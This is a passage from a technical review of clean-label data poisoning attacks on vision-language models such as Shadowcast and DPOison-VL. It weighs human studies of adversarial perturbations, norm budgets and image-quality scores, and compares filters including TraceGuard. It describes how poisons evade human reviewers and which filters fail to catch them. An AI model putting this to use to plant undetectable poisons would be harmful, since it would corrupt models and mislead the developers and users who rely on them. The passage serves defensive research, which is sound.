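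Another part of the experiment tested whether the perturbations pushed people towards a particular wrong answer. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The limit on the perturbation was slightly higher here, at 40 steps. Participants picked the intended class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, but the effect was statistically clear only in their faster answers.

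Elsayed and colleagues believed that people with unlimited time would generally still see the true class. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this with 50 people and the same large perturbations of cats and dogs. The error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% when the perturbations were upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the perturbations may have covered parts of the animals that people needed to see. People still named the animal correctly more than 86% of the time, with changes four times as large as a Shadowcast attacker would make.

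### A slight bias with unlimited time

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues limited the perturbations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, such as an omelette altered towards "cat" in one version and towards "truck" in the other. They had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck. The visible subject could not help them decide, so even a faint influence from the perturbations could show up in their choices.

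In this experiment, 389 people chose the networks' favoured version about 56% of the time, averaged over the four limits. The effect grew with the size of the changes but was already measurable at 2 steps, where people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%.

Two companion experiments, each with almost 400 people, also found a bias of a few percentage points. In one, both pictures showed a cat, altered to look either more or less like a cat to the networks. Asking which looks more like a cat is more natural in that case, but people might have simply preferred the sharper picture. In the other, one picture had its perturbation mirrored left to right, which kept the amount of noise equal but could make it more or less noticeable. Switching the question between "cat" and "truck" avoids both problems, because a preference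 for sharper or cleaner pictures would not change with the question. Together, the three results make a good case that the bias is real.

The bias did not stop people from recognizing the pictures. Participants made relatively few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them altered images one at a time and asked what each one showed, even with changes of up to 16 steps.

When participants compared perturbations made with two kinds of network, they judged those from vision transformers to look more like the intended class about 61% of the time. Vision transformers process an image as a grid of squares, as LLaVA-1.5's encoder does. The perturbations made with them tended to follow edges in the picture, which may be why people responded to them. This doesn't show that collisions made for CLIP have the same effect. The experimenters used several networks at once and made the perturbations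 survive rotation and resizing, whereas a collision only has to work on one encoder. They also tested broad classes such as cats and trucks, not the identities of politicians.

### Robust networks produce changes that people see

Perturbations influence people much more when the network used to make them is adversarially trained. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered photographs to 119 people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes in the main comparison, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Changes of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds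 made little difference to how often answers stopped matching the original animal.

These changes were larger than Shadowcast's. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total length of the change to 30, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in their images, that is about 20 steps per value. Changing every value by 8 steps gives a length of about 12. But the steering began to work at a length of about 9, when people chose the intended animal more than 10% of the time.

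One version of the experiment closely resembled a feature collision. The researchers averaged the robust network's features for 60 photographs of an animal, then altered other photographs until their features approached that average. People still tended to report the intended animal, but the effect was weaker on average than in the main experiment.

A perturbation that changed what people see would defeat the attack, because people who see a turtle in a photograph of a dog will reject the caption "dog". The attack works only if the encoder responds strongly to patterns that people mostly ignore, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features.

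### Do people and networks use the same features?

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, started a dispute about what such results imply about human vision. They showed people images that networks had misclassified and asked them to guess the network's label. Some images were abstract patterns that a network had classified as objects such as bagels. When 200 people chose between the network's label and one random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time.

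*Humans can decipher adversarial images* also tested people on the altered digits from Papernot and colleagues. Participants had to say which digit, other than the obvious one, a machine might have seen, and 89% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The published version concludes that people and networks give weight to at least some of the same image features, and suggests that people might help defend against attacks.

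Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how the original study counted agreement between people and the network. When people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 images, anyone who matched the network's label only twice counted as agreeing with it. By that measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. In the original data, participants chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images, against 2% by chance. For the altered digits, average agreement was 16%, against 11% by chance.

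Dujmović and colleagues attributed the remaining agreement mostly to guesses based on colour and simple shapes. For example, one pattern that a network had labelled "volcano" contains a bright orange curve. People can easily choose "volcano" when the other options are unrelated to the pattern, but not when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With such competing labels, agreement over ten images fell from 49.8% to 28.5%; choosing at random would give 25%.

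Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this objection and asked people to choose between the network's first and second choices. The average agreement was still 62%. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the network usually gave its first choice over 99% confidence, so people would not necessarily find its second choice a tempting alternative. Zhou and Firestone had also suggested that people might fail to match the network because their eyesight is less acute. But networks make mistakes even when an object changes colour or position, which people can easily see.

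The later experiments with two versions of one photograph are harder to explain by this kind of guessing, because both versions have the same subject and nearly the same colours. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. That seems right, but the patterns affect people much less than networks (52% against 85.3%). Dujmović and colleagues had already made a similar point about the brief-display experiment, in which people's accuracy fell by less than 10% while networks confidently gave the wrong answer.

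In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found large disagreements between people and robust networks, even though robustness might suggest that the two rely on shared features. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each led two robust networks to favour different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to divide it from another network, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

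People had to side with one of two networks on every picture, so the four networks' scores were bound to average about 50%. Scores near 50% therefore show only that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A better test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

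Reznik and colleagues consider their findings compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Robust training controls a network's answers only for small changes to natural photographs, and the generated pictures lie well outside that range. So people and robust networks can respond alike to small changes and still disagree about images that differ more from natural photographs. The results of Gaziv and colleagues are more relevant to poisons, which are slightly altered photographs.

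### What a reviewer can do with a faint impression

A bias of a few percentage points is too small to help a reviewer spot a poisoned image. Even if a reviewer had two altered versions of a photograph and knew which concept to look for, one choice would reveal almost nothing. Telling 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 judgments, enough to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. In practice, the reviewer sees one photograph of Biden, once, and only has to decide whether the caption is true, without being asked whether the photograph looks slightly more like Trump than it should. The experiments on naming suggest that people would nearly always accept the caption.

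A reviewer who looks for signs of tampering is more likely to spot them, but most laboratory tests make this much easier than it would be in practice. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a standard procedure for such tests. Participants must pass a colour-vision check and correctly pick out the altered image in at least five practice pairs. They then rate 106 images, including 50 altered ones and six attention checks. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), a study of logos hidden in training images for image generators, evaluators saw equal numbers of poisoned and original images.

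| People looking at the images | Share of images altered | What they could compare with an altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the study by Redgrave and Czajka | 80% | The original and three other versions, elsewhere in the series |
| Evaluators in *Silent Branding Attack* | 50% | Other images, shown one at a time |
| Participants in *How Real Is Real?* | 47% | Practice pairs seen beforehand |
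| Participants in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* | 20% | Four clean images in the same group |
| A reviewer of Shadowcast's training data with 50 poisons | 1.4% | The caption, which is true |

The share of altered images affects how people answer. Someone who knows that most of the images are altered has good reason to say "altered" when unsure. A reviewer who has never seen a poison is more likely to assume that a faint texture comes from compression or a cheap camera.

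A reviewer who noticed 80% of the 50 poisons in Shadowcast and wrongly suspected 10% of the 3,500 clean images would flag 40 poisons and 350 clean images. Only about one in ten flagged images would be a poison. But discarding all 390 would leave just ten poisons, fewer than the 30 that gave Shadowcast a success rate above 60%. For a small dataset, removing every flagged image might therefore be worth losing a tenth of the clean images. The 10% is an assumption, though, and the 80% comes from people who had just seen examples of what to look for.

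At five seconds per image, this review would take about five hours. Checking the 158,000 examples made for the original LLaVA would take about 220 hours, and few people could keep looking for faint textures that long. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that developers cannot recognize poisons by eye or inspect every image by hand. The workload claim is convincing for large datasets, but the paper reports no test on people to support the claim about eyesight.

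A more realistic experiment would give annotators an ordinary caption-checking job without telling them that a few of the images are collisions made for CLIP, then count how many of those they reject. None of these studies did that, so nobody yet knows how often a working reviewer would miss a Shadowcast poison.

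## What a limit of 8/255 guarantees about visibility

Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that reviewers will miss a poison rests mainly on the limit of 8/255. Relying on such a limit is common. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks with a norm, a single number for the size of a change. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the number matched human perception.

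### Two ways to measure a change

Subtracting the original photograph from the altered one leaves a list of changes, δ₁ to δₙ, one for each colour value. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines the two norms that matter most here:

maximum norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|)

Euclidean norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

The 8/255 limit applies to the maximum norm, which is the same whether one value changes by 8 steps or all 338,688 values in a LLaVA-1.5 image do. The Euclidean norm grows with the number of changed values, but it doesn't depend on where they are. With pixel values between 0 and 1, moving every value by 8 steps gives a Euclidean norm of about 18.3, and turning 111 black pixels white gives nearly the same norm. The first change might go unnoticed in a busy photograph, but a white block of about 10 by 11 pixels on a dark suit would be easy to see.

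The cap guarantees that if two neighbouring areas differ by more than 16 steps, the brighter one stays brighter, because it can lose at most 8 steps and the other can gain at most 8. Strong outlines, such as a pale face against a dark curtain, therefore survive, which helps explain why people still see Biden. The cap doesn't guarantee this for fainter differences. In a plain sky with a value of 200, an attacker could write a legible word without exceeding the cap by raising the pixels that form it to 208 and lowering the rest to 192.

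Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues for using norms partly because they are convenient to implement and to study mathematically. He also argues that some norms are better than others at keeping an image in its original class. A handwritten digit can be closer in Euclidean norm to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. In two of his pairs of different digits, at least one pixel differed by nearly the full range, so a small cap on the maximum norm would rule out such swaps. This is a good argument that the cap helps keep captions true, but it does not address whether people notice the change.

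### Why the same change shows in a clear sky but not in leaves

How easily people see a pattern depends on its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in each degree of the field of view. A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. The eye is most sensitive at a few cycles per degree. Finer patterns need more contrast, and beyond about 50 or 60 cycles per degree they blur into an even grey. People also overlook very gradual changes, such as a slight brightening from one side of a photograph to the other.

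Visibility also depends on the surrounding image, because a faint pattern is hard to see on top of another pattern of similar scale. Vision scientists call this masking, and it probably explains why Nightshade's changes show mainly on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. A norm gives the same noise the same score in leaves as in a clear sky. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) criticises norms for treating all pixels alike, when some matter more, such as those that form edges. Some attack designs account for these differences. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) describes one that preserves smooth regions, and *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) one that works on fine detail.

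Equal steps in pixel values also don't produce equal steps in perceived colour. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, illustrate this with a small patch of bright green. They added random noise of up to 15 steps to its green values, and the noise was plainly visible. When they added the same noise to its blue values instead, the patch still looked uniform.

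CIEDE2000, a formula published by the International Commission on Illumination, estimates how different two colours look. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a difference below 1, can see a difference of 1 to 2 on close examination, and can see a difference of 2 to 10 at a glance. Raising a mid-grey patch from 128 to 136 in all three colour channels, the full 8/255, gives about 2.9 on a standard screen, so two large patches that differ by that much would look different side by side. Poisons are harder to see mainly because their changes are small in area, alternate in direction and lie on top of a photograph.

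### Zoom, screens and thumbnails

The same image file can look clean or grainy depending on the screen, the viewing distance and the zoom. On a monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 centimetres, about 40 pixels fit into one degree of the reviewer's visual field. The finest pattern, in which bright and dark pixels alternate, has 20 cycles per degree. If the reviewer zooms in to 400%, the pattern drops to 5 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. On a phone with 460 pixels per inch, held at 30 centimetres and showing one image pixel per screen pixel, the pattern has about 47 cycles per degree and nearly disappears.

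Shrinking an image can remove the evidence. A labelling tool that reduces a photograph to a quarter of its width may average each block of 16 pixels into one. If the changes are unrelated from pixel to pixel and typically 5 steps in size, averaging reduces them to 5/√16, or about 1.25 steps. A broader pattern, like the word in the sky, would survive. A reviewer who approves images from thumbnails has therefore not inspected the files the model will train on. Glare or a dim screen can also hide differences in dark areas.

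Laboratory results also depend on viewing conditions. No participant in the study by Sen and colleagues used a phone, because the screen would have been too small. The results may therefore overstate what someone reviewing images on a phone would notice.

### What the scores for DPOison-VL measure

Jian and Yang went beyond the budget and measured the finished poisons with four standard scores.

| Poisons showing | RMSE (lower is closer) | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (1 means identical) | LPIPS (0 means identical) |
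|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0190 | 34.43 dB | 0.870 | 0.147 |
| Blue cars | 0.0194 | 34.26 dB | 0.897 | 0.244 |
| Green traffic lights | 0.0190 | 34.42 dB | 0.881 | 0.185 |

RMSE, the root-mean-square error, is the square root of the average squared change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a result of 0.019 corresponds to about 4.8 steps out of 255. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels:

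PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(1 / RMSE).

The lowest PSNR possible within the limit is 20 × log₁₀(255/8) = 30.1 dB, which occurs when every value moves by the full 8 steps, or 3.1% of the range. Random changes spread evenly between −8 and 8 steps would have an RMSE of 4.6 steps and a PSNR of 34.8 dB. The poisons contain slightly more change than this random noise would, even though the attack penalized large changes.

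Ordinary lossy compression can produce a PSNR of 34 dB, so that figure suggests moderate damage at most. But PSNR doesn't measure how the changes are arranged. The white block on the dark suit would have a PSNR of 30.1 dB, the same as 8-step changes spread over the whole picture. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of blur, which can look like a large change while hardly changing the pixel values.

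### SSIM and the problem of averages

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images in small windows and averages the results. With μ for the mean of a window, σ for its standard deviation and σₓᵧ for the covariance between the two images x and y, the usual form is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂).

The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the result stable when a window is very dark or very smooth.

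Unlike PSNR, SSIM accounts for masking, the tendency of texture to hide noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4.9 steps (a variance of 24), leaves the mean brightness unchanged and is uncorrelated with the image. SSIM's constant C₂ is usually 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. In a nearly uniform sky with a standard deviation of 1, the score is (2 + 58.5) / (1 + 25 + 58.5) = 0.72, but the same noise in leaves with a standard deviation of 30 gives (1,800 + 58.5) / (900 + 924 + 58.5) = 0.99.

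A photograph that is 40% sky and 60% leaves would average 0.88, which is within the range that Jian and Yang report. Their scores could therefore come from poisons that look clean in textured areas and grainy in smooth ones. One grainy area is enough to make a reviewer suspicious, so the lowest score within each image would be a better measure of stealth than the average.

SSIM can also be high for pictures of different things. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports a score of 0.89 between photographs of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it. A score near 0.9 is therefore not enough to show even that two images have the same subject.

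### LPIPS and the choice of network

Nightshade caps the LPIPS score, which compares the two images' features at several layers of a network, usually one trained to classify images. The score weights the squared differences by kind of feature and averages them over the picture. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to the judgments of people who saw a small patch from a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original.

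Even before fitting to human judgments, features from three classification networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, averaged over six test sets. SSIM and Euclidean distance matched them about 63% of the time, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Network features are therefore a modestly better guide than the older scores. People judged only which of two distortions looked smaller, so the test did not establish an LPIPS value below which they see no distortion.

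An LPIPS score also depends on the network used to compute it. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) notes that LPIPS has several configurations and uses the one based on the VGG network, while *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* uses AlexNet. Jian and Yang don't name their network, so their scores of 0.15 to 0.24 can't be compared with the LPIPS limit of 0.07 in *Nightshade*.

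Any distance based on a network's features has a further weakness, because adversarial changes can have an outsized effect on those features. Sen and colleagues measured such a distance at the point where people first noticed a change in a photograph of a macaw. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a projected gradient descent attack. The attack targeted the network that supplied the distance, so the gap may be smaller for LPIPS. Still, part of a poison's high LPIPS score could come from the network's sensitivity rather than from visible changes.

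The scores in the table are weak evidence about visibility, because SSIM and LPIPS rank the images in exactly opposite orders. By SSIM, the blue cars are closest to their originals and the photographs of Biden are furthest from theirs.

Jian and Yang also used a language model, GPT-6-luna, to check whether the altered images kept their original meaning. It judged that similar shares of the images had done so in all three tasks. Human evaluators assessed only the poisoned models' answers. A model's judgment that a picture still shows Biden is some evidence that the caption remains true, but it is poor evidence about visible noise, because a model may miss a texture that bothers a person or react to one that a person can't see.

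### The first change people notice

Sen and colleagues tested norms against human vision by letting people control the size of the change. Participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to alter it step by step until they first noticed a difference. The analysis covers 42 people who passed all the attention checks. In the conditions below, every affected value moved by the same number of steps towards the middle of the range.

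| Photograph | Values changed | Median size of change when people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | All colours in a central square, 101 pixels wide | 6 steps |
| Panda | All colours in the whole picture | 9.5 steps |
| Cat | All colours in a central square, 101 pixels wide | 12 steps |
| Cat | All colours in a central block of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 steps |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 steps |
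| Cat | 288 red values scattered at random | 62 steps |

The last two rows are a problem for any norm of this family. Both alterations change 288 values, so at equal step sizes every such norm gives them the same score, yet people noticed the change around the eyes much sooner. The panda results are stranger, because people noticed the change to the square before the same kind of change to the whole picture, although altering more pixels can never make a norm smaller. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

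They also included two standard attacks on a classifier. Their figures imply that the median viewer noticed one of these on the panda when it changed each value by about 4 steps on average. The median viewer noticed projected gradient descent on the macaw at a root-mean-square change of about 2 steps, compared with 4.8 to 4.9 for the poisons from DPOison-VL. Participants could watch the change grow and return to the original whenever they liked, which no reviewer of training data can do. The results therefore show that people can see changes well inside the 8/255 budget under good conditions, but not that a reviewer would spot those poisons.

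Sen and colleagues looked for a measure that stayed constant at the point where people first notice a change, but found none. They tried norms, SSIM, distances between network features, and the earth mover's distance, which measures the effort of turning one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. The closest was a norm based on cubed changes, which gives large changes more weight than the Euclidean norm does, but it still varied a good deal.

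### Changes large enough to alter the subject

Sharif and colleagues tested whether an image could stay within a published limit and still look like something else. For the maximum norm, they used 32-by-32-pixel photographs and a limit of 0.1, or 25.5/255. Separate groups of people, 99 in all, chose one of ten labels for each picture. They correctly labelled 91% of the unaltered photographs, 79% of those altered to fool a network while staying similar to the originals, and 36% of those altered to mislead people as well.

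That limit is more than three times 8/255, and the pictures were tiny. Two neighbouring areas that differ by up to 51 steps can swap order under it, compared with 16 under the smaller budget. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower limits may make it impossible to fool people. Their result means that limiting the norm isn't enough by itself to prevent people from being fooled, so each limit needs its own test on people. It doesn't mean that a Shadowcast poison could make Biden look like Trump.

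They found similar results for the other two measures. With a Euclidean norm of 6, accuracy was 57% for images designed to mislead people, compared with 93% for unaltered ones. In the third study, one of the researchers manually edited images of handwritten digits, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. People then labeled them as the original digit only 3% of the time.

### Large changes that people miss

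The 8/255 budget also excludes many changes that people would overlook. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a slightly shifted or rotated photograph. It looks almost the same, but where an edge has moved, a dark pixel may now be light. In their examples, at least one value changed by 87% of the range, or about 222 steps. SSIM also overstates such changes, and one slightly transformed picture scored only 0.36.

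Zhao and colleagues designed an attack that minimises perceived colour difference, as measured by CIEDE2000, and sets no tight limit on pixel values. They compared it with a standard attack that minimises the Euclidean norm, using 1,000 photographs and a specified wrong class for each. Both attacks always succeeded. The largest change in a picture averaged 17 steps with their method and 7.6 with the standard one, but their method's total perceived colour difference was about half as large (57 against 112).

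Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people find their changes harder to see. Their evidence is sample images and a score from the same formula that the attack was built to satisfy, so the attack's design partly explains the halved score. They report that their method does poorly in smooth areas with weak colours, such as a pale grey sky.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) altered the colours or textures of photographs and showed each result beside the original for three seconds to 598 online workers. Asked which picture was realistic, the workers chose the recoloured version 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell. The test measured realism, not whether people could see a difference, but reviewers of training data also judge realism because they don't have the original for comparison.

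All these experiments used attacks on classifiers, and none tried to make a feature collision by rotating or recolouring a photograph. They still show that people can notice some changes within the 8/255 limit and miss some that exceed it. The changes that exceed the limit unnoticed are the more serious problem for defenders. Sharif and colleagues point out that defences built to withstand changes within a norm limit failed against slightly rotated and shifted images, which people would have readily accepted.

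## Automated checks of image and caption: the TraceGuard comparison of 2026

Software may detect a poison that a reviewer misses, because programs that screen training data usually process images with a vision encoder, and a feature collision changes the features an encoder extracts. In September 2026, Li and colleagues ran four filters on data that contained poisons from Shadowcast or from MP-Nav, the method that picks easily confused concepts. Three filters came from earlier work, and the fourth was their own TraceGuard.

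| Filter | Shadowcast: poisons removed | Shadowcast: clean examples removed | MP-Nav: poisons removed | MP-Nav: clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 5.1% |
| VDC | 14% | 23.4% | 0% | 23.4% |
| Detect-CLIP | 50% | 5.0% | 10% | 2.7% |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 7.4% | 100% | 4.5% |

The clean data were the same MiniGPT-4 image descriptions that Xu and colleagues used. Jian and Yang count 3,439 of them. For a dataset of that size, the percentages in the table are consistent with 100 Shadowcast poisons and only 20 MP-Nav poisons. Without a filter, Shadowcast succeeded in 97.2% of tests and MP-Nav in 94.3%. This is a rare replication of Shadowcast's original success rate by another team, though again on a small dataset.

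### Checking one example at a time

CLIPScore measures how well a caption fits its picture. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined it with CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text:

score = 2.5 × max(cos(image features, caption features), 0).

A filter discards the pairs with the lowest scores. The score is good at detecting false captions. Hessel and colleagues tested it on an existing collection that pairs true captions with copies that contain one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher than the altered copy 87.2% of the time.

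*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) questions a vision-language model about the picture and compares the answers with the label. For the label "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed for flying. VDC discards an example if fewer than half of the answers fit the label. On CIFAR-10 images with hidden triggers and false labels, it caught 99.9% of the poisons and wrongly removed 2.75% of the clean images. But Zhu and colleagues call it inappropriate for clean-label attacks, because it depends on a mismatch between picture and label.

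A truthful caption defeats both checks as long as the checking model identifies the same subject in the image as people do, which may not always happen. An encoder on which the collision works would represent the image as Trump, so the image should score badly with a caption about Biden. Xu and colleagues made their main poisons for LLaVA-1.5's encoder, whereas Hessel and colleagues used a smaller CLIP encoder and VDC uses InstructBLIP, which has a third encoder. Collisions transfer imperfectly between encoders, so these models probably still represented the images mostly as Biden. Li and colleagues separately found that the typical Shadowcast poison had a somewhat lower CLIP score than the typical clean pair, but only 2% of the poisons fell below a cut-off that discards 5% of clean pairs. A check like VDC might work much better with the victim's own encoder, but the comparison did not test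 this.

VDC did worse than chance on Shadowcast. It discarded 23.4% of the data and caught 14 of the 100 poisons, while discarding the same share at random would have caught about 23. The poison captions may have been more accurate than the ordinary ones, since Shadowcast builds each caption from a fresh description of the picture.

Detect-CLIP looks for pictures with unusually few close neighbours in feature space, without comparing the pictures with their captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that pictures carrying a backdoor trigger tend to be isolated in this way. One of their measures, SLOF, divides the distance from a picture to its k-th nearest neighbour by the corresponding distance for each of its k nearest neighbours, then averages the results. If the picture's distance is 0.6 and each neighbour's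 is 0.3, SLOF is 2, which marks the picture as an outlier. A picture in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

In a collision, the attacker is trying to place a picture among pictures of another concept, so the picture need not end up isolated. This may be why Detect-CLIP missed half of the Shadowcast poisons and 90% of those from MP-Nav. The Shadowcast poisons it missed were enough for the attack, whose success rate was 0.5 percentage points higher after filtering than without a filter. This fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that about 50 poisons suffice.

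### Comparing neighbours by picture and by caption

TraceGuard's most useful measurement for detecting Shadowcast takes a picture and its caption, then compares the examples with similar pictures to the examples with similar captions. For an ordinary photograph of Biden, both groups should mostly show or describe Biden. A successful collision puts the picture among photographs of Trump while the caption stays among captions about Biden. TraceGuard can handle free text because it measures the similarity of whole captions, whereas Deep k-NN needed class labels to count as votes.

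The measurement, called Neighbor Disagreement, compares two routes through the dataset that start from the same example. The first goes to others with similar pictures, and from those to others with similar captions. The second takes these steps in the opposite order. Each route gives a list of probabilities for where it ends, and the score is the Euclidean distance between the two lists. Suppose each route ends at one of two examples with equal probability. If both routes lead to the same two examples, the score is 0. If they share one, the lists are (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½), and the score is √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71. If they share none, the score is 1.

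Neighbor Disagreement alone caught 90% of the Shadowcast poisons with a cut-off that flagged 5% of clean examples. Another TraceGuard measurement deletes a phrase from the caption and checks whether the rest fits the captions of similar pictures better. It caught 72%, which is consistent with the conflict often centring on a few words, such as a name.

The collision may not be the only cause of the disagreement. Shadowcast's captions repeat the same claim, and Li and colleagues found that they lie closer together than ordinary captions. Pairing similar captions with varied pictures could also make the two routes diverge. But when Li and colleagues weakened the poisons until the attack succeeded only 55% or 10% of the time, the disagreement also shrank, which suggests that the altered pixels matter. Measuring the disagreement for the same photographs and captions without pixel changes would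 show how much.

### From measurements to a decision

A clean example can also have an odd mix of neighbours, so TraceGuard does not rely on one score. It combines six measurements into five rankings of the dataset and counts how many of them place each example in the top tenth. It then picks one ranking to work from and decides how far down to cut. For each of a fixed set of fractions p, from 1% to 70%, it calculates the contrast c, the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. It chooses the fraction with the highest value of

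p × (c − 2).

If the top 5% has a contrast of 3.5, the top 10% a contrast of 3 and the top 20% a contrast of 2.2, the values are 0.075, 0.1 and 0.04, so TraceGuard selects the top 10%. Lastly, it looks for a better set, either by collecting examples that share an uncommon phrase or by finding a sharp drop in one of the measurements.

For MP-Nav, most of the improvement came from this last step. The first selection contained 5% of the poisons and 20.1% of the clean examples, and the final one contained all of the poisons and about 4.4% of the clean examples. For Shadowcast, the results are consistent with a cut at exactly 10% of the dataset, or 354 examples. Because there were only 100 poisons, a cut of that size would remove at least 254 clean examples even with a perfect ranking.

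Unlike LightShed, which had to learn Nightshade's pattern from many Nightshade examples, TraceGuard needs no examples of the attack and no estimate of how many poisons there are. Across 19 attack set-ups, most of them backdoors, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples.

### What happened to the trained models

Filtering with TraceGuard lowered Shadowcast's success rate by 97.0 percentage points and MP-Nav's by 93.7. CLIPScore and VDC each lowered Shadowcast's by 0.2 points. TraceGuard also seemed to do considerable damage, because accuracy on clean tests fell by 18.8 points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav. To investigate, Li and colleagues trained more models on the Shadowcast data, one for each row below.

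| Examples removed before training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| Those chosen by TraceGuard | 0.2% | 72.0% |
| All the poisons and nothing else | 0.2% | 69.5% |
| The same number as TraceGuard removed, picked at random from the clean examples | 98.2% | 93.0% |

The third row gives the accuracy of a model trained without poisons. TraceGuard's result is slightly higher, so filtering did not reduce accuracy below the level of clean training. Accuracy was higher before filtering because the poisons had raised it. Li and colleagues conclude only that removing poisons changes normal learning. A possible reason for the increase is that the poisons' captions also taught the model the right answers for the destination concept. Similarly, in Jian and Yang's tests, models trained with poisoned pictures of blue cars identified ordinary blue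 cars better than models trained on clean data alone. A developer who compared only clean accuracy before and after filtering might wrongly conclude that the filter had ruined good data.

Robust Instruction Tuning, a defence that changes training instead of filtering the data, lowered Shadowcast's success rate by 89.5 points and clean accuracy by 13.7 points. Against MP-Nav, it defended as well as TraceGuard but lowered clean accuracy by 36.8 points.

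### Where TraceGuard fails

The 100% result depends heavily on the encoder that TraceGuard uses to find neighbours. Li and colleagues repeated the test with four other encoders and kept all other settings the same. Each cell gives the share of poisons removed, then the share of clean examples removed.

| Encoder | Shadowcast | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (the default) | 100% / 7.4% | 100% / 4.5% |
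| CLIP RN50 | 2% / 5.1% | 0% / 5.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% / 11.3% | 0% / 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% / 49.9% | 100% / 53.3% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% / 7.4% | 0% / 9.7% |

Only the default encoder gave good results for both attacks. Defenders have no known poisons to test with, so they cannot tell in advance which encoder will expose the poisons in their training data. This weakness is more serious than the averages suggest, and it is the only one of TraceGuard's limits that Li and colleagues measured on Shadowcast itself.

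The tests of the other limits used different data or attacks. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from collections with no poisons, and 20% when the collection mixed several sources. In that mixture, it removed 41.4% of the examples from one source and 5.7% of those from another. Developers rarely know whether anyone has poisoned their data, so they would face these losses every time.

TraceGuard can also miss small numbers of poisons. When Li and colleagues varied the share of data poisoned by the BadCLIP++ backdoor attack, the filter found no poisons at the four rates they tried below 5%, though it discarded 10% of the data each time. The low rate can't fully explain this, because the Shadowcast and MP-Nav poisons made up less than 3% and less than 1% of their datasets, respectively. The mix of clean examples around the poisons probably matters too.

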